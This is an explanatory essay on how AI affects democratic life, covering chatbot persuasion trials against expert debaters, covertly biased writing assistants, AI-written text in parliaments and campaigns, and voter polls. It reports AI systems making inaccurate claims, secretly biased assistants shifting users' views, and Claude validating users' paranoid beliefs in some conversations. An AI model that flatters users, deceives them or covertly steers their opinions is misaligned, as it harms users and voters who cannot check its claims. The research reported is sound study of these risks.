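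False claims don't seem to make the models more persuasive, though. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Training another set of models on successful conversations made them more accurate without making them less persuasive. Inaccuracy therefore looks like a side effect of making many claims, and developers may be able to reduce it. But they will have little commercial reason to do so for political arguments if users cannot tell the difference.

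The American, Canadian and Polish chatbots had instructions to stick to facts, and most of their claims were accurate. But Vargiu and Nai report that in all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. Voters on one side can therefore get worse information than voters on the other, even when the chatbots for both sides have the same instructions.

### Newer models against human experts

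Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer AI models with skilled human persuaders. The experiments tested their persuasion on 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were talking to a human or a machine. The human persuaders included the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

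The chatbots were more persuasive than every group. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the chatbots moved them by 4.6 points more. Most of the debaters then returned for about eight hours of coaching. They practised against the same AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but they still lost by about 4 points.

The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers made it write messages of human length at human speed. Without those limits, it wrote nearly 300 words in under a second, while a debater needed about a minute and a half for 54 words. The limits also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. The advantage therefore seems to come from the volume of material, which most people could not check during a conversation. Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had made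 things up had almost no relation to the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

Because changing a survey answer is easy, the team also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Each participant could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had an unrelated conversation, those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who talked to a professional fundraiser gave about 7 pence more. This shows that AI persuasion can affect behaviour as well as stated opinions, though giving away part of a small bonus is much less serious than choosing a government.

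### How long the effects last

About a third of the effect in the American election experiment remained a month later, as did between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect in the 2025 British experiments. Participants had little reason to keep giving a false answer for that long, so the experiments probably changed some people's minds.

The 2026 study followed people for longer, asking 2,782 participants the same questions again in September, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The team had not registered this follow-up in advance. When participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on the amount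 donated.

A campaign that used a chatbot once, long before an election, would therefore lose most of the benefit. Repeated use might be more effective, and Hackenburg and colleagues list it as a subject for future research. Suppose that each monthly conversation adds 3 points and that a third of the total survives to the next month. The effect just after each conversation would then grow towards 4.5 points (3 + 1 + 1/3 + ...) but never exceed it.

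That sum may be too low. If two-thirds of an effect vanished every month, almost nothing would remain after ten months, yet 1.9 points did. Some of the change seems to last much longer than the rest, so it could accumulate over years of use. But people may tire of hearing the same arguments.

### Writing assistants that change their users' opinions

Many people accept a chatbot's help with writing, though most do not open one to hear a political argument. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant whose suggestions were secretly biased for or against social media. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that these people were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant as people who wrote without AI. They were also more likely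 to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up in 2026 with two experiments on 2,582 people, on topics including standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions. People who used a biased assistant moved towards its position by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Half a point on that scale is equivalent to 12.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect is roughly as large as that of a chatbot that openly argues for a position, although the experiments differ too much for a close comparison.

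Most users thought the suggestions were reasonable and noticed neither the bias nor the change in their own views. Even people who did not accept the suggested text changed their opinions, so a wish to be consistent with what they had already written does not fully explain the effect. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others about it afterwards, but neither meaningfully reduced the effect.

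Participants in the candidate experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and it still persuaded many of them. Disclosure rules like the one in Europe's AI Act therefore probably do little to protect people who read the labels, though they may have other benefits, such as helping journalists trace a campaign.

Writing assistants also offer one of the more plausible ways that concentrated AI development could threaten democracy. Mor Naaman, the senior researcher on the 2026 experiments, called their influence "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. If many people use the same assistant, its bias pushes them all the same way, whereas the biases of many different assistants might partly cancel out. However, the researchers deliberately biased the assistants in these experiments, so the results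 show what a biased assistant can do, not how biased the popular ones are.

### From a trial to an electorate

An effect of 10 points in a trial does not mean chatbots will move an election by 10 points. The trials measure the effect on paid volunteers who paid attention to a political conversation for several minutes. In an election, most people can close the chat window. Those who choose to talk to a party's chatbot may already support the party, and they will also hear from its opponents.

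A rough estimate for the whole electorate multiplies three numbers:

effect on the electorate = immediate effect × share of voters reached × share of the effect that persists

Suppose a campaign's chatbot has a proper conversation with 10% of voters a month before an election. If the immediate effect is 3 points and a third of it persists, as in the American experiment, the average effect across all voters is 3 × 0.10 × 1/3, or 0.1 points.

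If each point on the scale equals one percentage point in a person's chance of voting for the candidate, 0.1 points would be 10,000 votes in an electorate of 10 million. If those votes all came from the other candidate, the gap would change by 20,000. A change of that size would decide very few elections, though it would have exceeded the margin in Florida in 2000.

The share of voters a chatbot reaches matters as much as how persuasive it is. If half of all voters talked to a slanted assistant in the last days of the campaign, before the effect could fade, the same 3-point effect would produce a gain of 1.5 points across all voters. This is twice the 0.75-point gain estimated using a persuasion rate from television. It is also close to a worst case, because a general assistant would have to argue about the election with all of those people, and journalists would probably notice. If the other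 side had an equally good chatbot that reached as many people, the net effect could be close to zero.

A chatbot may also replace some other form of persuasion. A voter who spends ten minutes with a chatbot might otherwise have watched a misleading advertisement or talked to a well-informed friend. The trials compare persuasive conversations with no conversation or with a chat about something unrelated, so they cannot show whether the switch leaves the voter better or worse off.

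### Effects on norms and communities

Random assignment works best when a treatment affects only the people who receive it, but political influence often spreads from person to person. In 2010, researchers randomised messages on Facebook that encouraged 61 million American users to vote. *Social influence and political mobilization* reports that the message directly led about 60,000 more people to vote, and that another 280,000 voted because of its influence on their close friends. A study of the recipients alone would have missed more than four-fifths of the effect. The researchers could measure the indirect effect because they had data on recipients' friends, which a typical chatbot trial does not collect. Opinions may spread less easily than the decision to vote, so the ratio of indirect to direct effects cannot be assumed to be the same for chatbots.

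Influence between people can also hide an effect. If a persuasive chatbot changes what people tell friends in the comparison group, both groups will move in the same direction and the measured difference will shrink. Like the comparisons of towns with and without Fox News, a trial misses any effect shared by the whole country.

Slow changes are even harder to detect. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that party identity may take much longer to change than the few weeks of the X experiment. Changes in social norms are also hard to detect, because a trial changes a few people but not those around them. A student who gets a writing assistant for seven weeks still has classmates and teachers who expect essays in her own words. If every student had one for five years, teachers might stop expecting this, and students' idea of cheating could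 change too.

Researchers could capture some of these effects by assigning whole schools or towns at random and following them for years. But some places would have to go without a product that most people there already have on their phones, and the results would reflect a mixture of models no longer on sale.

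## How people use AI and what they think of it

Ordinary use of AI leaves traces in podcasts, press releases, parliamentary papers and AI companies' logs. Researchers can look for new habits in these records, but without random assignment they need another way to rule out other causes.

### ChatGPT's words in human speech

Early versions of ChatGPT used words such as "delve", "meticulous" and "showcase" far more often than people did. If these words become more common in writing, people may just be pasting in text from a chatbot. An increase in their use in unscripted speech would be better evidence that people's own habits have changed.

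Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, studied English-language podcasts. Their revised version covers episodes up to April 2026. After removing scripted episodes, they had about 737,000 hours of conversation.

Words also go in and out of fashion for reasons unrelated to AI. To account for this, Yakura and colleagues compared each word that ChatGPT favoured with a weighted mix of words that it neither favoured nor avoided. They chose the weights so that the mix's usage over time matched the favoured word's before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Any gap that opens after the release is the estimated effect. Economists call this method a synthetic control.

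Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than the comparison predicted, with a plausible range of 22% to 63%. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common. The researchers found no such rise when they reran the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out earlier. The increase in "delve" was just over 30% in business and education podcasts, and there was none in sports podcasts.

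Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024, and in a general sample of podcasts it later fell to 35% below the comparison. By then many people recognised the word as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models had begun to use it less. But "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common than before.

An experiment with 496 people suggests how a chatbot's words can spread into people's speech. Each person played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, for example "mug" instead of "cup". A few minutes later, when participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot, they used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

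People pick up words from one another to a similar degree, but a chatbot is unusual in how many people talk to it. Saying "delve" does no harm, and podcast hosts are not typical speakers. The worry is that attitudes might spread unnoticed in the same way, as they did in the experiments with biased writing assistants.

### How much text AI helps to write

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, measured the use of AI in writing consumer complaints, company press releases, job advertisements and United Nations press releases from January 2022 to September 2024. Their method estimates the AI-written share of a whole collection without judging any single document. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences and 5% of AI sentences. If it appears in 1.8% of the sentences in a collection, AI probably wrote about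 a fifth of that collection's sentences. The real method combines many words.

Liang and colleagues ran the same method on text from before ChatGPT to separate AI use from ordinary changes in language. It wrongly attributed 1.5% of complaint text to AI. The estimate then rose sharply a few months after ChatGPT's release, which is much too sudden for a normal change in style. On test collections with a known share of AI text, the method overestimated that share by about two percentage points. It also misses AI text that people have edited heavily, so Liang and colleagues regard their estimates as a lower bound.

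Given Yakura's findings, a detector may count people's own writing as AI's once they have adopted ChatGPT's vocabulary, but this effect is probably far too small to explain a share of 18%.

Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, looked at written statements to the British Parliament and motions in the Swedish one. They trained a detector on texts from before ChatGPT and on AI-written versions of them. Here are the main estimates from both teams:

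| Text | Before ChatGPT | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| US complaints about financial companies, share of text | 1.5% | 17.7% (August 2024) |
| Company press releases on Newswire, share of text | 2–3% | 23.8% (September 2024) |
| British statements flagged as a whole | 0.1% | 2.1% (early 2026) |
| British statements with at least one flagged paragraph | 2.4% | 15.5% (early 2026) |
| Swedish motions flagged as a whole | 0.03% | 6.5% (2025–26) |
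| Swedish motions with at least one flagged paragraph | 1.0% | 9.4% (2025–26) |

The paragraph figures are less reliable. The British rate had already risen to 3.5% in 2022, when ChatGPT was available only in the final month, so part of the later rise to 15.5% may be ordinary change in political language, though that is unlikely to explain all of it.

Suvanto and colleagues found no text that disclosed the use of AI, although the Inter-Parliamentary Union advises parliaments to label documents made with it. Politicians have long read out words written by their own aides, but now hundreds of them may use the same model.

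AI use also often goes undisclosed in journalism. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) classifies 5.2% of recent articles as AI-generated and another 3.9% as mixed, with higher rates at smaller papers.

Liang and colleagues found that AI text made up a slightly larger share of complaints from areas with fewer graduates (19.9%) than from areas with more (17.4%). AI may be helping people who find official letters hard to write, which would be good for democracy, but the study did not test whether their complaints succeeded more often.

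### AI in election campaigns

*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) cites a Wesleyan Media Project estimate that nearly $80 million was spent on broadcasting AI-made advertisements in the 2026 election cycle. That total covers only television and does not show how many of the advertisements carried a label.

Gueorguieva and colleagues studied the websites, emails and X posts of 12,977 candidates for American federal, state and local office from 2023 to 2025. Detection software flagged 7.6% of the text samples and 6.1% of the images as AI-generated. The researchers found an AI disclosure on one website and in none of the 505 posts with flagged images that they checked by hand.

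The figure for images is unreliable. In a test on 340 images, half of them made with AI, the software wrongly flagged roughly one in ten of those made without it. If it did as badly on campaign images, these errors alone could account for the whole 6.1%, and many of the 505 posts may have had nothing to disclose. The figure for text is more reliable, because independent tests found the text detector rarely mistakes human writing for AI.

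By 2025, 26 states had laws that banned deceptive AI material in elections or required a label on it. Gueorguieva and colleagues compared candidates in the same state before and after its law took effect, and found no overall difference in how much AI content they used, though candidates for federal office used slightly less. But nearly all these laws cover only "materially deceptive" content, and candidates can still use AI to write ordinary campaign text, so the overall amount of AI content is a poor measure of whether the laws prevent deception.

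### Voters who asked a chatbot

Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,499 eligible voters for the British government's AI Security Institute just after the July 2024 general election. They found that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of all eligible voters, had used chatbots to research political issues before the vote (*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, 2025).

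The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes this as information "directly relevant to their electoral choice". But the answer respondents chose covered current affairs and political issues in general. When asked separately where they had got political information in the past four weeks, only 9% named chatbots, while 54% named television. The 9% figure is probably the better measure of how many voters used chatbots for political information in 2024. But it is more than two years old, and ChatGPT has added several hundred million users since.

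Most people who used chatbots for politics trusted them, and 87% found them accurate. About 40% said chatbots had affected their voting intentions, usually by encouraging them to vote. These answers don't reliably measure actual influence, because people often don't notice when they have been influenced.

In a randomised trial with 1,147 people, Luettgau and colleagues found that chatbots improved political knowledge as much as a web search did. In a second trial, telling the chatbot to persuade or flatter its users made no detectable difference. Other British experiments found large persuasion effects, but their participants were arguing about policy rather than looking up facts. One of the researchers worked at Anthropic, whose model was among the three in the trial.

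### Conversations in which people defer to Claude

Anthropic has also studied its own chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. In some, Claude confirmed a user's belief that relatives and government agencies were spying on them. In others, it wrote dozens of romantic messages that users seemed to send unchanged.

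Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, 5% on society and culture, and fewer than 1% on software.

Signs of actual harm were even rarer. In 0.048% of conversations users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they appeared to have acted against their own values. These are probably underestimates, since people seldom return to a chatbot to say they regret taking its advice.

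Users gave the risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This is the most worrying result because competition may not solve the problem. A company that makes its chatbot less flattering could lose customers to one that does not. Among rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe risks also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

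Anthropic held the data, employed two of the four authors, and used its own models to classify the conversations. Outsiders cannot repeat the work, though a company has little reason to invent findings this unflattering. The check on the models' ratings was also lenient. They fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, and a rating of "moderate" counted as a match when the human chose "severe". The researchers also saw each conversation on its own, so they could not tell whether anyone deferred to Claude every day for a year.

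### What American voters say

Two-thirds of voters in NBC's November 2026 exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, NDTV Profit reported. NBC expected to question more than 75,000 voters at polling places, by phone and online, according to The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026). Chance has very little effect on the results of a sample that large, so the main risks are that some kinds of voters refuse to answer or that the wording of a question biases the result.

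More than half of voters said AI data centres were a major factor in their vote, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Big majorities, including most Republicans, opposed having one in their own community. Voters can object to a data centre's electricity and water use without caring how anyone trains a model, so this opposition does not necessarily amount to a mandate to regulate AI. Data centres were also an important issue rather than a decisive one, since voters could name many major factors and roughly nine in ten named each of government corruption and the cost of living (CBS News, 2026).

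Opinion seems to have worsened over the year before the election, though the evidence is weaker than it looks:

| Date | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Fox News, 1,005 registered voters | 50% call AI good for day-to-day life, 37% call it good for society |
| March 2026 | NBC News, 1,000 registered voters | 57% say the risks outweigh the benefits, 34% say the opposite |
| April 2026 | Fox News, 1,001 registered voters | 54% unfavourable, 43% favourable |
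| November 2026 | NBC exit poll | Two-thirds expect more harm than help |

Fox News' *How do voters feel about AI?* found in November 2025 that half of voters called AI good for day-to-day life. Five months later, Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* found that only 33% said it helped people's daily lives. But the later poll also offered the answer that AI made no difference, which 28% chose. The polls show that most voters are now negative about AI, but they can't show how fast opinion changed because they asked different questions.

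Neither party has gained much from this mood. Newsmax's *Poll* (2026) describes a March NBC poll in which 20% thought Republicans were better at handling AI and 19% chose Democrats. A third said neither was doing a good job. Either party could still win these voters over, but for now voters have no obvious way to turn their unease into policy by choosing one party over the other.

### A panel of European experts

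*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) used a Delphi panel to survey experts instead of voters. In a standard Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and answer again, often over several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague or to change one's mind. This study was a Policy Delphi, which aims to bring out disagreements and the reasons for them, whereas a standard Delphi usually aims for consensus.

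In the first round, in spring 2024, respondents could pick up to three risks to democratic societies. Concentration of power in AI companies was the most common choice, picked by 12 of the 22 respondents (55%). Disinformation was second with ten, so the two would have tied if one person had switched from concentration of power to disinformation.

The organisers invited 203 people for their expertise in digital and AI policy, and only 29 took part in either round. Of the 22 people in the first round, 15 came from academia, think tanks and campaign groups, and two came from industry. Those most worried about corporate power may also have been the most willing to reply. Because the participants were not a random sample, nobody can calculate a margin of error, and the 55% is not an estimate of what European experts think. The figure also came from the first round, before anyone had seen the other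 answers, so the Delphi procedure did not improve it.

About four in five of the panel's respondents thought AI would probably develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. Respondents wanted citizens to have more say in AI governance but considered this much less likely than desirable. They also thought enforcement budgets would matter more than clever drafting in keeping Europe's rules up to date. This fits the history of the American railroads, whose first regulators had little power to enforce the law.

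### Using what one distrusts

In the March NBC poll, 56% of voters had used AI in the past two months, and 57% thought its risks outweighed its benefits. As few as 13% of voters could be in both groups (56 + 57 − 100), if every voter who had not used AI thought the risks were greater. The real overlap is probably larger, but it can't be calculated from the published figures.

People can also use AI and fear it without contradicting themselves. A father may be glad of a chatbot that explains his tax form and still worry that his daughter will lose her first job to AI. In the April Fox News poll, voters were almost evenly split on whether AI helped or hurt their own lives, but 56% thought it hurt job creation and only 21% thought it helped.

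A jobseeker who writes her own applications while her rivals use a chatbot may lose out, and her choice won't change how employers behave. Growing use is therefore weak evidence that people approve of AI, or even that they would choose it if they could decide together. They may need a law or a shared norm to get what they want.

Public resistance to AI has some effect, at least where people can see what they are resisting. Data centres are large and require planning applications, and voters have blocked many of them. The word "delve" fell out of favour without any law once people learned to associate it with AI, although OpenAI's changes to its models probably helped.

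Most of the uses described here are much harder to see. Voters can't punish a politician for using a chatbot to write a speech if they don't know about it, and a norm against such speeches can hardly form if nobody admits to giving them. Labels would at least let people act on their dislike. But neither labels nor a rise in negative poll answers would show whether people could still do without AI. Following the same people for several years would give better evidence, by showing whether those who turn against AI use it less.
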